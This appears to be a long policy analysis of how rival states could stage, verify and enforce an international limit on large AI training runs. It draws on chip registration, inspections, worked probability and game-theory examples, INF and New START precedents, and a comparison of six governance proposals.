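A cluster of 1,000 chips would be registered less than two days before it could have completed a forbidden run. Only the largest clusters could finish one before their deadline, and those are the easiest to find. Owners of sites with more than 10,000 chips could keep the chips there if they installed monitoring and security equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored site, but would still own them and could use them for permitted work.

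Three arguments against waiting support this order. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a limit imposed only after clear signs of danger may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control inference as well as training, which is more intrusive. Each year of delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Delay therefore adds steps to the sequence. The third argument is the most convincing because it holds even for readers who doubt that superintelligence is near.

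The halt would still need preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have begun tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, and to have gathered intelligence on each other's sites. They also sketch a slower route for governments that are not ready to stop, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation:

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks.
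2. Each side tells the other once a year, in confidence, what its most consequential AI systems can do and where its data centres are, and gives notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the ban and test ways to verify how each side uses its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

On this route, limits begin only at the fourth stage. The United States and China do not appear to have finished the first stage, since they have not put their understanding on military AI in writing. An early halt is therefore MIRI's preference, while its staged route matches how governments have usually behaved.

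If one side stopped complying, the other would have given up progress it could not get back. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their proposed treaty. The treaty would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race might refuse.

### Would it help to start with allies?

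Belfield's plan relies on the United States and its allies' control of the supply of advanced chips. They would set up a public-private partnership to train frontier models at a secure site, in five phases. First, the governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance. Second, they train a model, with thorough risk assessments and tests. Third, if that goes well, they build a larger cluster with each new generation of chips. Fourth, they draw in the remaining private and national projects by giving the partnership priority for the best chips. Fifth, they make agreements with adversaries.

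Belfield considers the risk of theft too high to let rivals join the project. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run starts, how long it lasts, and how much computing power and which data it uses. They could pass some of that on to Beijing, along with redacted risk assessments and test results. A rival would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since one leader could not easily get several governments and companies to agree to one in secret. Belfield expects the site to eventually become the main place for inspections like those in arms control.

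Belfield compares the partnership with purely private and purely national projects on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and the prospects for peace, and last on feasibility. Its main weakness as a sequence is how long rivals would have to wait. Belfield expects a decision on each new cluster every one to two years, so even a pilot followed by two expansions could take three to six years before serious talks with China began. Meanwhile, China would face a coalition that was withholding chips while building the most powerful AI systems. China would have the motive and time to develop its own chip supply, which would weaken the leverage the plan depends on.

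The early phases are easier to justify. Allies could agree on definitions, practise inspecting one another's data centres and find out which devices fail, with less fear of espionage. None of this requires a joint training project or making China wait until the end.

### An exchange in five steps

Consider two rival countries, A and B, each with a million H100s. They want a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but do not trust each other enough to adopt it now. They could proceed as follows:

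| Step | What both sides do | What each side discloses | What it has lost if the other side leaves now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange lists of data centres with more than 10,000 H100s | Locations and numbers of chips | A list that satellite images could largely have supplied |
| 2 | Let inspectors count the chips at three sites that the other side picks | Layout and equipment of those sites | Details of three buildings |
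| 3 | Test taps and power sensors at one site each, using a public model | How well the devices work | No AI secrets, though the other side knows the limits of the tools |
| 4 | Commit to hashes of the records for every large run, and start no run above 10²⁷ FLOP for six months | When large runs take place, and roughly how large they are | Up to six months of work on its largest models |
| 5 | Adopt the cap, and check random segments on a trusted cluster | "Match" or "no match" for each segment | The progress it has given up since the cap began |

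Either country can leave without notice until the end of step 3, because neither has accepted a limit by then. From step 4 onwards, each has to give 60 days' notice, so that the other doesn't find out it has left only after a model is finished.

In step 1, the country that discloses second has an advantage unless the two sides remove it. Each could hand over a hash of its list before either reveals the list, so that country B could not shorten its list after reading country A's. B could still read A's list and refuse to reveal its own. A neutral state could prevent this by holding both lists and releasing them together.

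Each step prepares for the next. Inspectors use the lists to choose sites, and engineers learn during the visits where they could place the devices. The test measures how large a violation the devices might miss, and negotiators use that result to work out how tight a cap they can enforce.

The steps also give each country some evidence about the other. Suppose A begins with a 40% estimate that B is honest, and that an honest government has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four steps, while a cheating one has a 60% chance. By the formula for informative steps, A's estimate rises to 77% before the cap begins. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats each step as an independent test, whereas a patient cheater that expected to gain only from breaking the cap would complete all four.

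The exchange must keep benefiting both parties after step 5. If they gained nothing more from cooperation once the cap was in place, each would be tempted to leave just before that point, and a government that expected this would hesitate to begin. Continuing inspections provide part of this benefit, since a country that leaves can no longer inspect the other's data centres.

### Small steps or one large one?

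The strongest argument for small steps is that they limit exposure while trust is low. In the example, a country that adopted all five measures at once would open its sites and stop its largest runs while it still saw a 60% chance that the other side was cheating. If it adopted them one at a time, that chance would be 23% after four steps. Small steps also let governments correct mistakes along the way. Scher and colleagues note that arms control has usually developed in stages, and Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation among the best practices for verification.

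A large simultaneous step is better in other respects. Both sides get the main benefit, a limit on the other, at the same time as they accept the burdens. With small steps, they bear the burdens of disclosure for years before any limit applies. Small steps also give a government that plans to cheat more warning. If it knows that inspectors will start counting chips in a year, it can hide some now. Gathering intelligence before the talks become public would reduce this problem but not remove it.

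How urgent the danger is may decide the matter. Let a be the chance that both governments accept a plan, t the number of months before its limits begin, and m the chance in each month that somebody trains a model that makes the limits pointless. Then

chance of limits in time = a × (1 − m)ᵗ.

Suppose governments have a 60% chance of accepting small steps that lead to a cap after 24 months, and a 20% chance of accepting a large step that leads to a cap after 10 months. Let m be the chance, each month, that it becomes too late for a cap. If m is 3%, the small steps have a 29% chance of producing a cap in time, and the large step has a 15% chance. If m is 10%, the small steps have a 5% chance and the large step has a 7% chance, so the large step is better. The two options are equal when m is about 7.5%, which means a 61% chance that it becomes too late within a year.

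If a crisis doubled the chance of the large step being accepted from 20% to 40%, the large step would be better whenever a year's delay had more than about a 29% chance of being too late. The importance of timing helps explain why people who agree about the dangers disagree about the order. Someone who expects fully automated AI research by 2028 can reasonably think that several stages would take too long, while someone who expects it in the 2040s has little reason to accept so much exposure at once.

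Governments can prepare for both. Kokotajlo imagines Plan A more as constant contact between hundreds of officials than as a treaty that two leaders sign before going home. He compares it to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which spied on each other or guarded against spying throughout. Officials with that much practice could carry out a large step much faster.

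Steps 1 to 3 of the exchange would be useful under either approach. The harder decision is whether to add a limit before the devices are ready. A loose, temporary cap like the one in step 4 seems worth trying, because chip counts and inspectors could support it and a party that left would have lost only months. It would have to start soon, because the largest runs are growing and will exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP before long.

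## How is trust kept, or lost, once checking has begun?

Suppose countries A and B, with a million H100s each, have adopted their cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each will find mistakes in the other's records, and eventually one will see a reading that nobody can explain. To preserve the agreement, they have to tell mistakes from cheating while there is still time to act, without accusing each other every few weeks.

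### Starting from an agreed count

Baseline inspections establish the figures against which inspectors judge later findings. Under the INF Treaty, each side updated its list of missiles and sites within 30 days of the treaty taking effect on 1 June 1988. Inspectors then had 60 days to compare the lists with what they found, and American teams visited more than 100 Soviet sites. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each could check that total against a starting figure its own inspectors had checked.

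A first register of chips will contain errors. Suppose A's inspectors find 3,700 chips at a site where B declared 4,000, and B replies that 300 went back to the manufacturer for repair the week before. An agreement could give each party 60 days to correct its register without penalty, as long as it explains every change and the other side can test the explanation, in this case against the manufacturer's repair log. Both sides should keep the original entries so they can check whether the errors tend to favour one party. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower the count, the chance that ten in a row favour B is about one in 1,000.

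Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full data on their nuclear forces every six months and notified each other of changes in between, usually within days. They sent more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or nearly six a day. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check, so the host risked being caught if it lied about any of them. These regular exchanges also showed officials on both sides what ordinary errors looked like, which helped them recognise an unusual one.

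Both treaties had a standing body for disputes, the Special Verification Commission for INF and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START. These bodies met in private, so a government could admit a mistake without a public defeat. They also agreed on technical procedures that the negotiators had left open, such as how to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which INF banned, from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles' warheads were arranged differently.

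Some technical disputes became diplomatic ones. In March 1990 the Soviet Union sent several missiles out of its factory at Votkinsk without letting American inspectors X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the X-ray machine. The United States protested. Partly because both governments still wanted the treaty, they settled the procedure within weeks and the monitoring continued.

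### From an anomaly to a finding

In the seventh month, a sensor at one of B's sites, which has 100,000 H100s, shows more power use than the declared work explains. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets deadlines for what follows. B must acknowledge A's question within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If A is still not satisfied, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for one, B has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

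The table adds plausible times for the steps that have no deadline in the draft. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the whole site has been training a forbidden model at 40% utilisation since the anomaly began.

| Step | Days allowed | Day it ends | Computing done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A studies the readings and asks B | 3 (assumed) | 3 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B explains | 5 | 8 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
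| The Council calls for an inspection | 2 (assumed) | 10 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B admits the inspectors | 1 | 11 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Inspectors examine the site | 7 (assumed) | 18 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The Council reaches a finding | 5 (assumed) | 23 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At this site the procedure finishes about six days before the run would exceed the cap. A site with 700,000 H100s could exceed the cap in about four days, before B's explanation was due. Operators of large sites should therefore have to save and suspend a disputed job until the dispute is resolved. An honest operator would lose a few days of work, and A would no longer have to choose between waiting and retaliating.

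In this example, the inspectors discover that the operator was running undeclared stress tests on replacement chips. The Council finds a breach of the reporting rules but no forbidden training. B agrees to declare such tests in advance, and A may install a second power meter for six months, a result both governments can defend at home.

Under MIRI's draft, a guilty B could block an inspection of its own site or a finding against itself, because the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. With only two members, the equivalent rule would let each order inspections of the other, up to the annual limit. MIRI's draft partly compensates for the veto. Its technical body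 must give both governments everything it collects, unfiltered, and each government runs its own verification effort, so A could reach a conclusion even if the Council did not.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 checks, of which one concerns a real violation. The method catches 90% of violations and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of honest cases. On average there will be 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.01, or about 10, false ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

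0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) = 8%.

An alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a given case is a violation about 80-fold, from 0.1% to about 8%. That is enough to justify a question, but it would be a poor reason for sanctions.

A second check of the same quality changes the result, but how much depends on the rule for combining the two:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | False alarms per 1,000 checks | Chance that an alarm is right |
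|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Either of two checks | 99% | 20 | 5% |
| Both of two checks | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
| At least two of three checks | 97% | 0.3 | 77% |

Requiring two checks to agree makes an alarm credible, but it raises the share of violations missed from 10% to 19%. A third check reverses most of that increase but costs more, so in practice inspectors would run one cheap check everywhere and use the others only when the first raises an alarm. They would then follow up about 11 cases instead of 1,000, but any violation that the first check missed would not be checked again.

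These figures assume that the checks fail independently. Two sensors that draw on the same faulty power reading may both be wrong at once. If the second raises a false alarm half the time that the first does, an alarm from both is right only 14% of the time, instead of 89%. Similarly, two instruments from the same manufacturer, or two analysts who have read the same intelligence report, provide much less evidence than two independent sources would.

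The best argument for Baker and colleagues' six layers is that chips, outside devices and people have different causes of error. A cooling fault can distort a power sensor's reading but is unlikely to make an engineer report a secret project. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". They are not fully independent, because several depend on the same declarations, and a government that has silenced its staff weakens all three layers that rely on people.

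An agreement would have to limit how many alarms reach diplomats, since a sensor on every chip at a large site could raise thousands an hour. Technicians on both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one event, then group alarms and discard those with known causes.

### What if the evidence stays ambiguous?

The hardest case is when the host refuses further access, because inspectors can then neither strengthen nor dismiss their suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest treating such a refusal as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and also making the refusal itself a breach of procedure. The procedural breach is easier to defend because inspectors can prove that the host refused access without proving what they would have found, and the parties can set a fixed response in advance.

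The presumption should be applied carefully, because honest governments also have secrets. Suppose 10% of honest governments and 80% of cheating ones would refuse a visit to a site. If A has only one alarm, with an 8% chance of being right, B's refusal raises the chance of a violation to 42%. If two independent checks already agree, the refusal raises it from 89% to over 98%. A sensible rule might therefore treat a refusal after one alarm as grounds for closer monitoring, and a refusal after two as grounds for suspending the site's large jobs. The host could avoid both measures by offering another way to answer the question, such as recomputation on the trusted cluster.

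The INF Treaty shows how an ambiguous accusation can lead to an agreement's collapse. Its inspections ended in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty provided for. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. Washington at first withheld many details to protect its sources, and did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. The treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. In early 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, but this could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew that August. The commission could not replace inspectors with a right of access, and American intelligence persuaded Washington and its allies but gave Moscow no reason to concede.

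Findings about AI may be harder still to settle. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently check against objective standards. Chip counts and power readings can be checked this way, but judgements about an experiment's purpose cannot, so responses that depend on such judgements will probably be slower.

### How New START lost its inspectors

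New START's inspections ended in stages, and the first was harmless. In March 2020, after 328 inspections in nine years, the United States and Russia agreed to suspend visits because of the pandemic, but they set no date for resuming them. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. That November, Russia postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides could have dealt with the dispute.

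In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of the New START treaty for refusing inspections and talks. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, citing American support for Ukraine, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads and launchers. To press Russia to return, the United States stopped sharing its six-monthly data in March and most notifications in June. Russia did not return, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

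Neither government openly abandoned the limits before then, but confidence in them had already declined. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2022 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. If US inspectors had been visiting Russian bases, the United States would probably have known whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

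An AI agreement could guard against some of this. Any pause in visits could end automatically on a set date, with cameras and power meters covering the gap. The parties could give inspectors standing visas and flight permission, so that sanctions over other matters did not affect them. It is less clear that the injured side should respond by withholding its own data, since that made both countries' forces harder to judge. None of these measures would keep a government in an agreement it no longer wanted. The loss would also come faster with AI, because countries can still count missile silos by satellite after inspectors leave, but satellite images cannot show what a chip is computing.

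### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

The response window can shrink even if both sides comply perfectly. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both countries stop trying to make AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. They go on installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.
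2. In the model, quadrupling the computing devoted to research doubles its speed. The speed at which either country could do research therefore doubles every year, although neither is using it.
3. If the follower starts to cheat on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after two years of honest compliance, it has far more chips and needs only 5.74 months.
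4. To prevent the follower from gaining an advantage, the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that window. The shorter the window, the more monitoring this takes.
5. Monitoring costs money. Once it costs either country more than cooperation is worth to it, that country will refuse to pay, and the agreement fails.

Gan assigns each outcome a value. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, an open race 1, and waiting while the other side races 0.6. A discovered cheater ends up in the open race. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would discover a cheater, and w the window in months. Cheating does not pay if

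1 − e^(−m × w) ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32%.

The left side is the chance of discovery within the window. It reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and joint restraint raises it by 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
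|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Other assumptions move that date considerably:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
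| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| The leader takes one month to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never, even at the start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes joint restraint safer, and so more valuable, without making a race or a secret advance more attractive. The figure for half-price monitoring stops at 31.8 because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after that point the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Each month spent on restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, which is a strong reason for firm deadlines in the consultation procedure. Cheating is hardest to deter between near equals. A follower with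 as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The leader's threat to restart also has to be credible. At the much higher risk of catastrophe in that project's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so the threat is not credible at first. Safety research makes it credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

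The model leaves out the harm that transparency does to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare. If each country loses a third of its gain from cooperation by opening its sites, the most that either will spend on monitoring falls to 1, the window must be at least 10.3 months, and the agreement fails at about month 6 instead of month 18.9.

Gan also assumes that findings of cheating are always correct. If there is instead a 10% chance of a false finding that starts an open race, and a cheater's prospects stay the same, joint restraint is worth 2.35, the necessary window rises to 9.8 months, and cooperation ends at about month 8. With a 20% chance, cooperation could not begin. In this model, cheaper monitoring that raises more false alarms could leave the parties worse off.

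Deterrence in this sense also falls well short of safety. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would have to spend 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The most reliable conclusion is that a long pause needs either monitoring that improves as it goes on or a limit on the growth of computing power. MIRI's draft would allow its Executive Council to cap annual chip production for this purpose. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

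### Who may change the limit?

Better algorithms have a similar effect on a cap. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to rule out the same models. The lower cap would be much harder to enforce, because about 235 H100s running at 50% utilisation could break it in a year, compared with about 6,300 for the original cap. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

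The draft treaty distinguishes three kinds of change. Its technical body proposes new definitions and procedures, which either member of the Executive Council can veto. In an emergency, the body's director-general may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the list of forbidden research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Amendments to the treaty itself need the Council's consensus. All parties meet every three years to review the agreement, and other countries may recommend amendments but not vote on them. The technical body can test models trained under the limits to see whether the thresholds are still low enough, so a proposal to change them would come with evidence.

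If either side can veto a change to the cap, it tends to stay the same. A government whose developers had found a more efficient method would gain from an outdated cap, and could keep it by doing nothing. The parties could instead agree at the start that the cap falls by two-thirds every year unless both decide otherwise. But a research ban might slow progress so much that this schedule became needlessly strict. A more modest rule would lower the cap only when agreed tests showed that smaller runs were reaching a stated ability. In either case, the rules should specify what happens to a run that was legal when it began, since a sudden change could put an honest developer in violation.

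### Leaving the agreement

States rarely accept a treaty they can never leave. New START required three months' notice, INF required six, and MIRI's draft requires 12. A notice period gives the other side time to prepare, provided the departing state keeps to the limits until the period ends. If that state starts racing on the day it gives notice, a long notice period could do harm by holding the other side back. After two years of Gan's pause, a follower that did this would catch up in under six months, so a leader that had to stay paused for 12 months would respond too late. The other side should therefore be free to restart as soon as the departing state breaks a limit.

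Governments can also stop complying without giving notice, as Russia did with New START's inspections. MIRI's draft tries to deter this. A state that withdraws must give up or disable its large clusters, and it remains subject to what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft reserves these for a last resort, requires a public statement of the target and the conditions for stopping, and asks other parties not to treat them as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to comply with that request after an attack on its territory. If the attack was based on a false alarm, the agreement would have caused the kind of conflict it was supposed to prevent.

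Scher and colleagues mention three further options that they left out of the draft. Each country could have a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. All three would take effect faster than sanctions, but they would also give a rival, or anyone who stole its codes, power over hospitals, banks and armed forces that depended on the chips. If each of two governments had a 2% chance a year of using its switch by mistake or in an unrelated crisis, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did so within five years.

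Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. This would reduce the risk of error, but if the accused state is one of those parties, it can protect itself by withholding approval.

### Undoing the growth in computing

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo warns that if Plan A's deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. At the rate of growth Gan gives, a tenfold increase would take 20 months and a hundredfold increase 40. Because of this risk, Plan A would have the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal.

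The reasoning is good, but the parties would have to destroy their chips when they trusted each other least. If A destroyed nine-tenths of its chips and B did not, B would have ten times as much computing power. They could proceed in rounds, each destroying 10% of its remaining chips while the other side watched. Cheating in one round would then give either side an advantage of at most about 11%. But destroying nine-tenths of the chips would take 22 rounds, or about five months at one round a week, and a country that still had a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

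Equipment that disabled the chips remotely would be much faster, but it would have all the dangers of a mutual switch. It might also give governments a reason to strike first. A government that expected the deal to collapse could try to disable its rival's data centres while protecting its own, and each government would know that the other was considering this. A dispute that talks might have settled could then lead to attacks on data centres.

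The promise could also be hard to believe, because keeping it would damage the economy. In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and AI systems and robots produce most goods and services. Destroying the newer data centres would shut down much of that economy. A government might accept the loss if it thought the alternative was an uncontrolled race, but its rival could not be sure that it would.

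Limiting chip production from the start would leave less to destroy. Scher and colleagues note that if the parties got rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for superintelligence. They chose monitoring instead, to keep the benefits of existing AI. A cap on new production is a compromise between the two, and it seems safer than a promise to destroy chips during a crisis. But it would remove much of the growth that is supposed to attract countries to Plan A.

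## Which obstacles to acceptance recur across the proposals?

A government may refuse an agreement even if it believes the checks would work. Six proposals anticipate reasons for refusing and suggest answers: the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, MIRI's draft treaty, Plan A, whole-lab inspection, and the preparations that IFP recommends. In the tables below, "yes" means that the proposal treats something as an obstacle, "partly" that it touches on it, and "no" that the obstacle plays no part in its main argument. The entries for Plan A are based on accounts by Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the plan, and by Rodriguez and Cox.

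Four of the obstacles concern the checks themselves:

| | Exposure of secrets | Hidden computing | Immature tools | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Yes. Use devices that release only a verdict | Yes. Combine chip records, staff and intelligence | Yes. Fund research, pilots and trial attacks | Yes. Watch only the most advanced AI, and slow chip production if necessary |
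| Harack and colleagues | Yes. Run private tests in a data centre both sides have verified | Yes. Cover small data centres too | Yes. Work seriously for a few years | Yes. Design the checks for fast progress |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Yes. Accept the risk, because a race is worse | Yes. Find old chips and track new ones | Yes. Rely on inspectors until devices work | Yes. Restrict research as well as training |
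| Plan A | Yes. Publish methods and keep weights secret | Yes. Monitor about 99% of AI computing | Yes. Use cruder off-switches until better ones are ready | Yes. Set a limit on capability that rises slowly |
| AI Frontiers (whole-lab inspection) | Yes. Accept exposure, because secrets leak anyway | Yes. Compare chip sales with visible projects | Yes. Send people instead | Partly. Slow down before dangers outrun governments |
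| IFP | Yes. Use devices or AI inspectors that reveal very little | Yes. Gather intelligence on foreign data centres | Yes. Pay for testbeds, prizes and a trial data centre | Yes. Write guidelines in advance |

The other four concern whether governments would want the agreement:

| | Unequal gains | Surveillance and concentrated power | Military computing | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Partly. Check promises to share models | Yes. Leave small-scale computing alone | Partly. Check limits on military models | Yes. A crisis may create it |
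| Harack and colleagues | Partly. Agree separately to share knowledge, chips or benefits | Partly. Build privacy into the checks | Yes. Make the checks safe for secret work | Yes. Cheaper and safer checks make more deals possible |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Yes. Accept the loss of the American lead | Yes. Keep powers narrow and under international control | No | Yes. Begin with smaller steps |
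| Plan A | Yes. Share methods, and give other countries chips | Yes. Regulate industry instead of consumers, and spread AI among many firms | Partly. Leave almost no chips outside inspected sites | Yes. Have a plan ready for when alarm grows |
| AI Frontiers (whole-lab inspection) | Partly. Both countries face the same dangers | Partly. Act early to avoid harsher controls later | No | Yes. A political shock may create it |
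| IFP | Yes. Avoid rules that penalise caution, and extend the American lead | Yes. Avoid powers that invite misuse | No | Yes. Take steps that are useful anyway |

Secrecy, hidden computing, immature tools and a lack of political will appear as obstacles in all six proposals. The speed of change appears in five, surveillance and concentrated power in four, and unequal gains in three. Only Harack and colleagues treat military computing as a central problem.

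These counts do not measure importance. Military computing appears least often, but a government could reject a treaty over it alone. The six documents are also not independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and MIRI's draft, and IFP thanks Mauricio Baker for his comments. Such overlap is hard to avoid because, by IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. None of the documents comes from a government or a Chinese institution. Researchers who want verification to succeed may also write most about the obstacles they know how to reduce.

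### A freeze favours whoever is ahead

IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep that lead throughout the pause. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A could be unacceptable in Washington because it gives China access to research methods and time to catch up, but that a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

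An example shows when a deal is still possible. Suppose each month of American lead is worth 1 point to the United States and costs China 1 point. Without a deal, Washington expects its lead to grow to 12 months, while Beijing expects to cut it to 2. An agreement would fix the lead at x months and spare each country D points of danger. Both would accept if

12 − D ≤ x ≤ 2 + D.

If D is 4, Washington insists on a lead of at least 8 months and Beijing accepts at most 6, so no deal is possible. If D is 6, both accept any lead between 6 and 8 months. Better checks help by raising D, because an agreement removes less danger if the other side might secretly break it. But they don't change the two governments' different expectations of the race.

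IFP's strategy is to extend the lead, in the best case to over two years, through tighter chip controls and other measures. A longer lead makes agreement easier only if Beijing expects it too. If Washington came to expect a lead of 24 months while Beijing still expected 2, D would have to be at least 11. If Beijing's expectation also rose, to 20 months, a D of 2 would be enough.

The best reply is to trade something that one side values more than the other loses by giving it up. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could check how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries, which would also bring American companies more revenue. Suppose D is 4, and such sales are a gain of 4 points for China and a loss of 1 point for the United States. Washington then needs a lead of at least 9 months and Beijing accepts up to 10, so a deal becomes possible. Friedman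 also considers conditional relief from export controls worth trying. The two governments would still have to agree on x, even though engineers can make such sales safer.

### Do companies want a pause for their own benefit?

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at one of Fudan University's AI governance centres, casts doubt on the company's motives. On 1 June, a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The researchers add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months.

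American critics have similar suspicions. The Fudan analysis quotes the industry analyst Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

The timing is suggestive but fits more than one explanation. A binding pause would also limit the growth that investors pay for. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that financial pressure can speed a company up or slow it down. A developer that has to show growth releases products faster, while one that can't pay for enough computing may postpone training. Financial pressure alone therefore cannot explain a call for a pause.

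Governments don't need to know why a company proposed a rule if they can check that the rule binds that company. A cap on the size of training runs constrains the largest developers first, because smaller ones were not going to reach it, while freezing every developer at its current level protects the leader. Rules with high fixed costs also favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 0.2% to the expenses of a developer that spends $10 billion and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. A threshold that exempts the smaller company removes that disadvantage.

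### Could chip monitoring become general surveillance?

Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules Orwellian. Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their runs. Alexander compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which burden factories, pharmacies and doctors but have not put the public under surveillance. He guesses that the chip industry, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would join the most heavily regulated 5%.

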